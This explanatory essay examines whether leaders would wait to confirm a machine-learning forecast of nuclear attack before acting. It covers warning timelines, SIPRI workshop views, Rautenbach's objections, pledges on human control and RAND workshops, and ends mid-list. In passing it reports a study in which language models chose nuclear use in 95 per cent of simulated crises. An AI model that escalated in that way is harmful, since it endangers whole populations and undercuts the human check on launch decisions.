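# Would leaders in a nuclear crisis wait to confirm an AI forecast before acting?

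## Nuclear warning and where an AI forecast would fit

Nuclear early warning is the effort to learn that another state is attacking, or is about to attack, before its warheads land. The systems that the United States and the Soviet Union built during the Cold War detect missiles after launch. Machine learning might provide a statistical estimate of how likely an attack is before any launch, based on signs such as troop movements and intercepted messages. Experts at workshops of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) thought leaders would probably seek confirmation before acting on such an estimate. The researcher Peter Rautenbach replied that fear, failing systems and growing trust in machines could lead them to act before they had it.

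Suppose two nuclear-armed states are a week into a crisis. Their conventional forces have exchanged fire, and a computer model at a military headquarters in one of them puts the chance of a nuclear attack within the next day at 80 per cent. Infrared satellites have detected no launch, and radars have detected nothing in flight. An officer has to decide whether to wake the head of government, who would then have to decide whether to act on the forecast before more evidence comes in.

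### From launch to the president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect attacks and to order or prevent nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and the Pentagon is now replacing many of them. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, quote General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that the purpose of these systems is to "know when to shoot", to know that the order is authentic, and to know when to stop.

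Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, worked out how a warning would travel through this system in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). He assumed an attack by Russian missiles with a flight time of about half an hour. In the table, NORAD is the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US–Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings.

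| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the hot exhaust of the rising missiles and send the data to several command centres at once |
| 4 | Warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command must report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
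| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president receives updates and deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order, and land-based missiles leave their silos |
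| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |

The president has at most about seven minutes of this time to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives a lower figure of two or three minutes at best. Much of the rest goes to checking the warning and getting missiles out of the ground. A 1975 RAND report, listed among the National Security Archive's declassified documents (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference with the president in time, in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

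Submar attacks would leave even less time. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in roughly ten minutes, which is when the first briefing ends on Blair's schedule. In 1968 a Strategic Air Command history, also in the National Security Archive's collection, suggested firing on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might stop American missiles from leaving their silos. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines offshore would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

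### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects radio waves reflected off solid objects. Because they fail in different ways, something that causes an error in one will seldom cause an error in the other at the same time and place. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts how a Soviet warning system registered sunlight on clouds as missiles in 1983. Sunlight returns no radar echo, so it would not have caused the same error in a radar.

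American procedure makes this a rule called "dual phenomenology", which *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes as confirmation from two independent sources "using different physical principles". Congress required the study, and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried it out for the Pentagon. According to the study, human analysts also interpret the data and consider whether an attack makes sense given the international situation, and a conference then compares several independent sources before anyone settles on an assessment.

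It is not entirely clear how strictly the rule applies, or at what stage. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert goes out only once at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Blair's timeline, however, the president is called between minutes 4 and 9, and ground radars detect nothing until minute 10 at the earliest. The most likely explanation is that the rule governs the final assessment that an attack is under way, while satellite data can be enough to start the conference. On that reading, the president is called and briefed on the options after a "medium or high confidence" assessment, and the radar evidence arrives while the president is considering them.

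A forecast cannot meet this test because there is no plume to photograph or warhead to track before launch. Any second source has to provide some other kind of evidence.

### Detection and forecast

A detection is a sensor report that a launch or attack has begun. The report may be false, but the event has either begun or it hasn't. A forecast is about what an adversary will do, which the adversary may not have decided yet. Even when an excellent forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of attack, the attack may never come, because the adversary can change its mind, perhaps in response to what the side with the forecast does.

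Military writers make a related distinction between tactical warning, which is notice minutes ahead that an attack is under way, and strategic warning, which is notice hours to months ahead that an adversary may be preparing one. A forecast is strategic warning in this sense, but usage varies. Saltini and colleagues use "strategic warning" for the whole apparatus, including satellites and radars, and Chambers and colleagues call notice of an impending attack "pre-tactical warning".

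Their account of pre-tactical warning is the closest public description of what an AI forecast would do. A state planning a nuclear attack would try to hide its preparations but would probably reveal some signs, such as movements of its nuclear forces or deliberations and orders that others could intercept. Analysts can recognise these signs only if they know what normal activity looks like. During the Cold War, American watch teams maintained such a baseline for Soviet forces every day, but Chambers and colleagues judged in 2019 that the skill had withered. Software could rebuild the baseline from far more material than a watch team can read: satellite images of bases and ports, the volume and pattern of military radio traffic, shipments of fuel and spare parts, troop movements and reports from agents. The Soviet RYaN programme attempted something similar in the 1980s with human collectors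 and a computer.

An AI forecast could enter the chain at several points, most naturally well upstream of the missile-warning crews. Strategic Command already acts as the clearinghouse for intelligence on other states' nuclear forces, and from there a forecast would go to the president's advisers and the National Security Council, which has hours or days to deliberate. A forecast could also trigger an emergency conference even if no missile had been launched. The Congressional Research Service says that conference follows an attack "or an anomalous event", and Chambers and colleagues note that any senior participant can convene one whenever it seems necessary. A forecast might also appear on the visual decision aid for presidents that the Air Force was developing in 2019.

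A forecast can bring a nuclear launch closer even if nobody decides to act on it directly. Chambers and colleagues wanted better pre-tactical warning and thought false positives would do limited harm, because the aim was to "spur planning and deliberation, rather than execution". That holds as long as the forecast is used only for planning, but it would probably also affect how analysts judge sensor alarms. In the same study, analysts judge an alarm partly by the international situation, and a forecast of 80 per cent would be a large part of the situation that day. A faint satellite signal that a crew would dismiss on a quiet day might then be rated "medium confidence" and lead to a call to the president.

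### Which kind of strike it would be

Launch under attack, which many writers call launch on warning, means firing one's own missiles after sensors report incoming ones but before those land. It matters mostly for missiles in silos, which cannot move, whereas submarines on patrol can hide and bombers can take off. According to the National Security Archive, the option entered American war plans and official policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, surveyed the long-running dispute between critics who hold that the United States and Russia in practice plan to launch on warning and defenders who stress the capability's value for deterrence. Chambers and colleagues side with the defenders, saying that successive American administrations have kept the capability but have not relied on it, because enough of the force would survive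 an attack to retaliate.

A pre-emptive strike comes earlier, when one side attacks because it believes the enemy's attack is imminent. A preventive strike comes earlier still, when the attacker does not believe any attack is close but wants to remove a threat it expects later.

Firing on a forecast would be closest to pre-emption. It could not be launch under attack, because no attack would have begun. In pre-emption, leaders are usually pictured acting on specific evidence, such as missiles being readied on their launchers or an intercepted order. A forecast may instead rest on a pattern across thousands of small signals, none of them alarming by itself. If the forecast covered several months rather than a day, firing on it would be preventive war. If the forecast was wrong, the side that fired would have started a nuclear war.

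American planners treat nuclear pre-emption as a possibility. Chambers and colleagues write that the United States could strike North Korea's nuclear forces first, as anticipatory self-defence, if it had warning that North Korea was preparing to use them. They concede that in other cases the intelligence about an adversary's intentions would be "far more ambiguous", and that a president would still feel that waiting increased the chance of being hit. An AI forecast would be an attempt to quantify that ambiguity.

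### What leaders could do, and what would count as confirmation

Much of the disagreement about whether leaders would wait turns on what they would be waiting to do. "Acting" covers a wide range, roughly in order of how hard each step is to take back:

- calling the National Security Council together, reviewing plans and pointing more satellites at the suspect bases
- using a hotline, or warning the other side in public that its preparations are visible
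- hedging measures, meaning steps that prepare for an attack and can be undone: dispersing bombers, sending more submarines to sea, moving the president or the successors to safety
- raising the alert level of the missile force, or telling warning crews to expect an attack
- a cyber or conventional strike on the adversary's launchers or command posts
- a nuclear strike.

A government could take the first three steps within hours and still be waiting for confirmation. Some take time, which is a reason to start early. American bombers, for example, are not on alert from day to day and need notice before they can fly with nuclear weapons. These steps also carry risk, since the adversary will see submarines leaving port and may draw its own conclusions. The difficult case is the one at the end of the list.

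Confirmation means evidence about whether the attack is real from a source other than the forecast, and stronger evidence generally comes later. An agent inside the adversary's government might report whether the leadership has given an order, though few states can count on having such an agent or on reaching one within a day. Satellite or aircraft imagery might show warheads leaving storage or mobile launchers driving into the forest, but a state may move its launchers either to protect them or to prepare to fire them. The model may also have already used the agent's report or the imagery to make its forecast, in which case neither would be independent confirmation. Detection by satellite and radar is much stronger evidence, but it comes only after launch, when leaders are back to the half-hour in Blair's table. A nuclear explosion, for which the United States keeps a separate network of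 detectors, would settle the question, but too late for anyone who hoped to forestall the attack.

### What the public record shows about AI in NC3

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American missile-warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and people deciding what the tracks mean. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology more relevant to forecasting, which would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss.

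Informed observers differ on how far AI integration has gone. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration of advanced AI has begun. They have firm evidence in General Cotton's 2025 statement to Congress, which called AI central to modernising NC3, with the final judgement left to humans. They also cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the American nuclear weapons laboratories, but these are weaker evidence because they cover research tasks and model testing. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though projects such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* listed intelligence analysis,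 targeting and decision support among the parts of the nuclear enterprise that AI was already entering.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a forecast of nuclear attack would come from intelligence analysis, where the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest. Such a forecast could reach a president through ordinary intelligence channels without anyone having approved the use of AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

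Official commitments to human control would still allow an analyst to read an AI forecast and pass it on. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" at every step essential to advising the president on nuclear use or carrying out the president's decision. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, an American envoy repeated the promise in October 2025, and Congress has enacted the same language. In November 2024, China joined the United States in stating that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Chris McGuire called it "profoundly wrong" to read the American position as a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and said AI would greatly help early warning.

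None of these accounts describes a working system that forecasts nuclear attack, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because so much of NC3 is classified. Saltini and colleagues had to infer the likely uses of AI from open documents for that reason. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that how each country is building AI into its military is "a well-kept secret".

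A forecast would enter quite different command systems in other nuclear states. Russia, like the United States, has a large Cold War network under a single decision-maker and can launch on warning. Saltini and colleagues write that China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, so it can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan give authority to committees under their prime ministers and keep their few command posts close to the capital, where one strike could do a lot of damage. Outside analysts generally think that both countries store most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which slows any launch and makes early notice more valuable. A state with few satellites and radars of its own would also have less data to check a forecast against.

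## The case that leaders would wait

The expectation that leaders would wait comes from a few paragraphs in a long SIPRI report. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) records what experts said at a series of workshops on machine learning and nuclear weapons. The first workshop met in Stockholm in May 2018 (EastWest Institute, *Dr. Lora Saalman Joins SIPRI Workshop on Impact of Technologies*, 2018), so the experts were judging the machine learning of the late 2010s, which was far weaker than today's.

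The participants knew the subject but did not speak for governments. The fourth and last workshop, in New York, drew more than 25 academics, diplomats, lawyers, and military and technical specialists from eleven countries, according to the EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*. Those countries included every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea. Boulanin and colleagues do not name the people whose views they report, and in the passage on AI forecasts they do not say how many held each view.

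### What the participants expected

The workshops discussed a scenario in which a state's forecasting system detects signs that an adversary may have begun preparing an attack, and the state strikes first. The participants saw many flaws in this scenario.

One Russian expert doubted that anyone could build such a system. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945, so a model would have no modern examples to learn from, and because attacks are so rare, even a well-trained model would have trouble with false alarms. Programmers would have to rely on war games, which are always simpler than reality, and would struggle to decide how much each sign of an attack should count. A country's assumptions about its enemy could easily enter the software at that point. For example, if planners believe that the enemy would send its submarines to sea before attacking, the simulated enemy will do that too,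 and the model will learn that belief as fact.

Even if engineers did build the system, the participants "found it hard to believe" that a state would trust it enough to launch a nuclear attack on its output alone. A remark by participants at the Stockholm workshop helps to explain why. They said that an opaque, unpredictable system might be useful against an adversary, but that commanders want their own systems to be predictable.

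Boulanin and colleagues write that participants thought decision makers would "probably" try to confirm the forecast with other sources, including human intelligence. They say only that leaders might also wait for tangible evidence of an attack, such as a missile launch detected by early-warning systems. Some later retellings combine the two claims and describe leaders as likely to wait for a detected launch.

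The difference matters because a state can confirm a forecast and still fire first. Suppose an agent in the enemy's defence ministry reports that the leadership has approved a strike. A president who then attacks has acted as the participants thought probable, since the forecast was not the only evidence. If the forecast and the agent were both wrong, the president has started a nuclear war. Only a leader who waits for a detected launch is sure not to strike before the enemy has launched something, or appears to have.

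The passage also mixes two kinds of strike. Its heading refers to a "preventive" first strike, while the sentence about trusting the system refers to a "pre-emptive" one. An adversary in the early stages of preparation may be weeks from attacking, which leaves time to task satellites and question agents. Waiting then carries little risk, and the participants' expectation is easy to accept. It is much harder to be confident in that expectation when the forecast is of an attack within the day, a case the passage does not treat separately.

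The participants found it more credible that a state losing a conventional war, or expecting to lose one, would use nuclear weapons to make up for its weakness. AI would be only one of several reasons for that weakness. Boulanin and colleagues concluded more generally that it was hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use. Pre-emptive wars of any kind are rare, which gives their view some support.

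### Why one alarm would not be enough

Another argument for waiting came up when workshop participants discussed a modern version of the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that the missiles on the screen were not real. In the workshops' version, a warning system that uses machine learning reports an attack by mistake, and commanders have minutes to decide whether to launch. Some participants feared that operators would trust the new system too much to check it because it was better than the old one.

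A Russian expert replied that states had learned their lesson, because "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time". States that keep nuclear weapons on alert have had to build their procedures around false alarms. They would not authorise a launch based on one system, or even one type of system, and would check the information against several others. Boulanin and colleagues extend this point to machine learning, arguing that such states would probably combine several warning and surveillance systems, each with its own algorithms and training data.

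If a state will not fire on a satellite warning of missiles already in flight, it has even less reason to fire on a model's estimate that missiles may fly tomorrow. This is probably the best argument for expecting leaders to wait, because it rests on how warning organisations already work, not on anyone's character. But the expert was talking about detections. Before a launch, a state could check a forecast only against other forecasts and intelligence reports. It would also be hard to train the models on separate data, since every model of a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulations.

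The argument also applies to few countries. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that only Russia and the United States had nuclear weapons deployed and ready to launch within minutes. Other participants objected that some nuclear-armed states might lack the money or the will to meet the same standards, and that an insecure government might rush to add machine learning to its warning systems with little regard for the risks. They repeatedly mentioned North Korea. They did not expect a Petrov-style incident involving North Korea, India or Pakistan except in a deep political crisis or a war, because these states reportedly had no early-warning systems or deployed nuclear weapons at the time.

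That exception removes much of the reassurance, because a deep crisis is when a leader would ask for a forecast. There is some evidence of restraint in such conditions. In February 2019 a suicide attack killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India and Pakistan then bombed each other's territory, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons. But the expectation that leaders would wait has to hold for every nuclear-armed government. Participants from India and Pakistan made a similar point about faked videos and recordings, saying that one state believing them would be enough to set off a nuclear crisis.

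### Why leaders would keep the decision to themselves

A more recent argument starts from the interests of politicians. In February 2026 the press widely covered a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Singer (2026) replied in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that no government would put a model in that position, because political leaders are confident in their own judgement. Singer argues that leaders who would not let software choose a Supreme Court judge would certainly not let it make the most important decision of their lives, or blindly follow its advice when they disagreed with it.

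Singer adds that a democratic leader who proposed this would soon lose office, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds launch authority. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. China's most secret work may not appear in published requests, so this evidence is weaker than the large sample makes it seem.

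This is a persuasive argument against handing over the launch decision, but weaker evidence that a leader would wait. Singer has in mind a leader whose own judgement conflicts with the machine's forecast, but in a crisis the two may well match. A president who already suspects an attack is coming, and then sees a forecast of an 80 per cent chance, gives up no authority by ordering a strike. Self-confidence may even make the order more likely. Singer thinks overconfident people may be a greater source of miscalculation than faulty machines, and that leaders who are short of time tend to fix on the first ideas they hear.

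Singer also claims more than the argument needs in saying that a leader would be most unlikely even to consult an AI about a nuclear strike. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether a leader would really ignore the best political and military adviser there has ever been, even as one adviser among many. Even leaders who don't consult an AI may receive its work through their staff. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, where it helps to interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, quotes that testimony in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

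### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed governments have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine, all but Israel and North Korea. The table lists the main American, Chinese and Russian pledges and a UN General Assembly resolution. The two national reports in the table were submitted to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

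| Date | Who made the pledge or demand | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2024 | US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | the "execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use |
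| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI |
| May 2026 | United States, national report | "informing and executing" the president's decisions, in all cases |
| 2026 | Russia, national report | nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement in "a decisive role" |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the US Treasury secretary | military decisions that use AI |

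The wordings differ in how early a person has to be involved. "Informing" a president's decision would include preparing the assessments the president reads, so it might cover a forecast. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision itself. Congress adopted wording close to the Nuclear Posture Review's but narrower, because it covers only carrying out a decision, which starts after the president has made it.

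The latest promise is the vaguest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

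The UN resolution is more detailed, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urged governments to publish policies barring those systems from starting a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining.

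These votes show that governments willing to state the principle for themselves were unwilling to have the General Assembly demand it of them. They do not show that governments want machines in charge. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance regime" for the technology. General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding in any case.

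None of the pledges in the table sets a standard of evidence for ordering a strike. A president could receive a forecast of 80 per cent from an intelligence officer, ask no questions and order an attack a minute later. If the officer had read the forecast before passing it on, and human crews carried out the order, the president could claim to have kept every American promise in the table. The pledges establish who authorises a launch, but they give little reason to think that this person would wait to confirm the forecast.

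They are also weak evidence of restraint, because the governments gave up so little by making them. Singer says the 2024 agreement was easy to reach because neither Biden nor Xi would ever have considered giving the decision to a machine. If so, the promise did not require either of them to change anything.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that combining many sources of data with AI could create "false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' nuclear decisions. A person would still make the decision in that case, but using information that nobody had properly checked.

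### Replies and proposals

Defenders of the pledges can point to what the words have meant in practice. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, a human "in the loop" of nuclear command has historically been someone who would "verify and analyze the information" from the warning systems as well as decide on a launch. If so, the American promise about "informing" the president already requires someone to check a forecast before the president sees it. This is a fair reading, but governments have not committed to it. The Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns weapons that need a human operator to select and approve each target, and does not address evidence. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about national positions or about what "human control" means. Russia has opposed the phrase "meaningful human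 control" in international agreements because it has no clear definition in law.

Another reply is that critics compare AI with an ideal that no president has had. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* accepts that machines could in effect end up making decisions in place of people, but argues that AI should be compared with how presidents would decide without it, and that better decision support might help them in a crisis. That could well be right about a tool that sets out the weaknesses in a warning. It would be a reason to design forecasts that way, but it does not show that leaders would wait to confirm the forecasts they get.

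*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) treats international limits on AI as hard to verify, and favours limits that each state sets for itself, along with AI that strengthens human oversight. A state could set itself a rule about evidence without waiting for a treaty, but other governments would have little means of knowing whether it followed the rule in a crisis.

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", and proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Software that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. One SIPRI participant had similarly asked that different people run the warning systems and authorise launches. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball also calls for independent audits and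 regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations.

Firebreaks would stop a machine from launching missiles, but a forecast could still influence a leader if an adviser read it out over the telephone. Audits look more useful, because an auditor could ask which sources a forecast had used and how often earlier forecasts had been wrong. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would reduce the pressure on a leader to decide before the evidence is available.

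Governments have done little so far to turn any of this into rules. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members held their first meeting on military AI under UN auspices in Geneva in June 2026. Kimball described the results as inconclusive. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. In September, however, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). A working crisis line would give a leader another way to check an alarming forecast, though an adversary that was preparing to attack would deny it.

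Under their no-first-use policies, China and India promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, although India's doctrine allows nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. A government that kept to such a policy could not launch a nuclear strike based on a forecast alone, however certain it seemed. But participants at the SIPRI workshops on East and South Asia openly discussed whether China or India might abandon no first use, and several thought that American advances in precision weapons and missile defence could push states to do so.

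## The case that leaders would not wait

In *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, Rautenbach (2022) repeats the SIPRI participants' view that no state would launch a nuclear attack on a forecast alone, then writes, "I personally question this confidence". The reply takes up one paragraph of a report of about forty pages and gives three reasons, each in a single sentence. Rautenbach had studied emerging technology and nuclear deterrence at the London School of Economics, and wrote the report, dated 9 November 2022, on a fellowship with the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative.

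Rautenbach has no experiment on leaders to support these personal doubts. The report urges donors to fund war games that might provide some evidence, but warns that players in an earlier game were often too aggressive, probably because it was only a game. The SIPRI participants had no experiment either, so both sides are making informed guesses.

The system Rautenbach has in mind would look for patterns that tend to come before an attack, much as some police forces use software to predict where crimes will happen. One precedent is the Soviet RYaN programme, in which some 300 operatives tracked 292 indicators, including whether the Americans had taken their founding documents off display. Another is RAID, a Pentagon research project designed to predict what an enemy force would do over the next five hours. Rautenbach allows that such a system might in theory be the safest way to pre-empt an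 attack, if it were unbiased and better than human analysts.

### Fear and failing systems

Crises are unpredictable, Rautenbach writes, and strong emotions or the failure of other systems could leave leaders with "less patience than imagined". Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. In a nuclear crisis leaders will feel strong emotions, and some of the satellites, radars and links they depend on may fail. (A prediction about conditions.)
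2. Leaders under that strain will wait for less time than experts expect when discussing the matter calmly. (A prediction about behaviour.)
3. In some crises, confirmation will take longer than that. (A prediction about conditions.)
4. Therefore some leaders will act on the forecast before anyone has confirmed it.

The case that leaders would not wait combines two different situations. In one, a frightened president is too impatient to wait for confirmation that might arrive within the hour. In the other, a careful president who has lost satellite coverage might be willing to wait all night and still learn nothing, and would then have to decide without the evidence that the SIPRI participants expected leaders to look for.

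It is also unclear whether fear would make a leader act or wait, since a leader may be afraid of being hit first or of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Rautenbach elsewhere lists fear, guilt and panic among the reactions that may have led people to hold back in past crises. Fear could have both effects, but the argument then depends on when one fear outweighs the other, which Rautenbach does not explain.

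### Trust that becomes almost implicit

Rautenbach's next reason is that people's relationship with machines could change until they trust them almost implicitly:

1. Machine assessments will become more accurate and more common in military work. (A prediction about technology.)
2. As this happens, people will come to trust them almost without question. (A prediction about behaviour.)
3. A leader who trusts a forecast that much will see no need for a second source. (A prediction about behaviour.)
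4. Therefore such a leader will not wait.

Rautenbach says only that this could happen. The pattern comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who describes people as moving from inflated expectations of a new technology to reluctance to rely on it, and then to overconfidence. Psychologists call this overconfidence automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

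This trust would be unusually hard to establish in a system that forecasts nuclear attacks, because it could have no record of predicting real ones. Leaders would have to trust it because of its record of predicting other events, such as conventional offensives or missile tests, or because they trusted AI in general.

Trust is a problem only if the system doesn't deserve it, so the argument relies on the technical flaws that Rautenbach describes at length. A model trained largely on simulations may fail in a crisis unlike any of them while still showing high confidence. Rautenbach had also warned two months earlier, in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022), that human bias could distort a model's warnings while the president assumed the assessment was balanced.

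### What the forecast is for

The last reason is of another kind. Rautenbach argues that waiting for early-warning systems to confirm the forecast would "completely negate" the reason for deploying it. The argument needs a premise that Rautenbach leaves unstated, which is the fourth one here:

1. A state deploys a forecasting system so that it can act before the enemy launches. (A claim about what the system is for.)
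2. Satellites and radars can confirm an attack only after launch. (A fact about sensors.)
3. So a state that waits for them loses what it wanted from the forecast.
4. Leaders will not accept that loss. (A prediction about behaviour.)
5. Therefore leaders will not wait.

Without the fourth premise, the argument shows only that waiting would be wasteful, not that leaders wouldn't wait. Governments often buy a capability for one purpose and then decline to use it for that purpose when the need arises.

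The second premise matters too. In Rautenbach's summary of the SIPRI workshops, leaders wait for evidence such as a detected launch, but the participants thought it probable only that leaders would check the forecast against other sources. A spy's report can arrive before a launch, so waiting for one would not necessarily make the forecast useless. Whether the first premise is right depends on what else a state could do with early notice, and Rautenbach's own list includes preparing for the attack and hindering it, as well as going on the offensive.

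### Doubt as a safeguard

The three reasons draw on a wider thesis about why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Rautenbach concedes that it is hard to explain why something has not happened, but argues that human uncertainty was a key factor. Stanislav Petrov and others held back because they were not convinced by apparently reliable reports of an attack. Computers had reported those attacks with high confidence, so on this view it was good that people did not fully trust computers.

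Automation could remove that doubt without anyone deciding that it should. Strategists use "pre-delegation" for an order that lets commanders use weapons in set circumstances without asking again. Rautenbach also uses it for a less formal arrangement, in which an analyst receives a forecast from a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect, has no time to test it, and passes it on. The analyst's superior assumes that the analyst checked it, and the president assumes that the superior did. Each of them has the authority to object, but if none does, the model's forecast in effect becomes the assessment with no human check on it.

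A RAND war game that Rautenbach cites shows the more familiar kind of delegation, in which people choose to let a machine act. Players representing the United States and Japan set their air defences to run automatically. When North Korea fired a missile over Japan, the defences shot it down and then fired on North Korea, which neither player had intended. In Rautenbach's scenario nobody chooses to delegate, so there is no obvious moment to object.

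The historical evidence for the thesis is suggestive but thin. Rautenbach cites a count by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais of 37 episodes between 1945 and 2017 that people have linked to near-use of nuclear weapons, 25 of them crises and 12 technical incidents. None ended in a nuclear attack. That fits Rautenbach's explanation, but it also fits the more comforting explanation that the people in charge were prudent, or that they were lucky. It also gives the SIPRI participants some support, since people who have doubted their warning systems for decades might doubt a forecast too. This history is a reason for alarm only if Rautenbach is right that AI will remove that doubt.

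### Experts who shared the worry

Other experts had raised the same possibility before the SIPRI workshops began. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on three workshops that RAND held in California and Virginia in May and June 2017. Each workshop had 15 to 19 participants. They included AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials, and looked ahead to 2040.

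Geist and Lohn considered, among other cases, an AI adviser with no connection to any launcher. They reasoned that by 2040 an AI might play parts of military war games better than any person, and that commanders would then probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. They called this trust "potentially unjustified", because success at a game, or at planning a driver's route, is little evidence of how well an AI would advise in a nuclear war.

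Some participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Geist and Lohn noticed that the split seemed to follow age, with the people likely to hold power by 2040 more comfortable giving up some control. If so, what the SIPRI participants said may have been true of the leaders they knew but not of the next generation. But this was an impression from a few dozen people, and experts at a later workshop, in 2025, disagreed about the effect of age. Some thought older leaders would be slow to trust AI, while others replied that leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do.

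Geist and Lohn sorted opinion at the RAND workshops into three camps:

- "Complacents" thought that judging whether an enemy was escalating was too hard for AI. A machine that could do it better than people, they argued, would be better than people at everything. That was a stronger reason for calm in 2017 than it is now.
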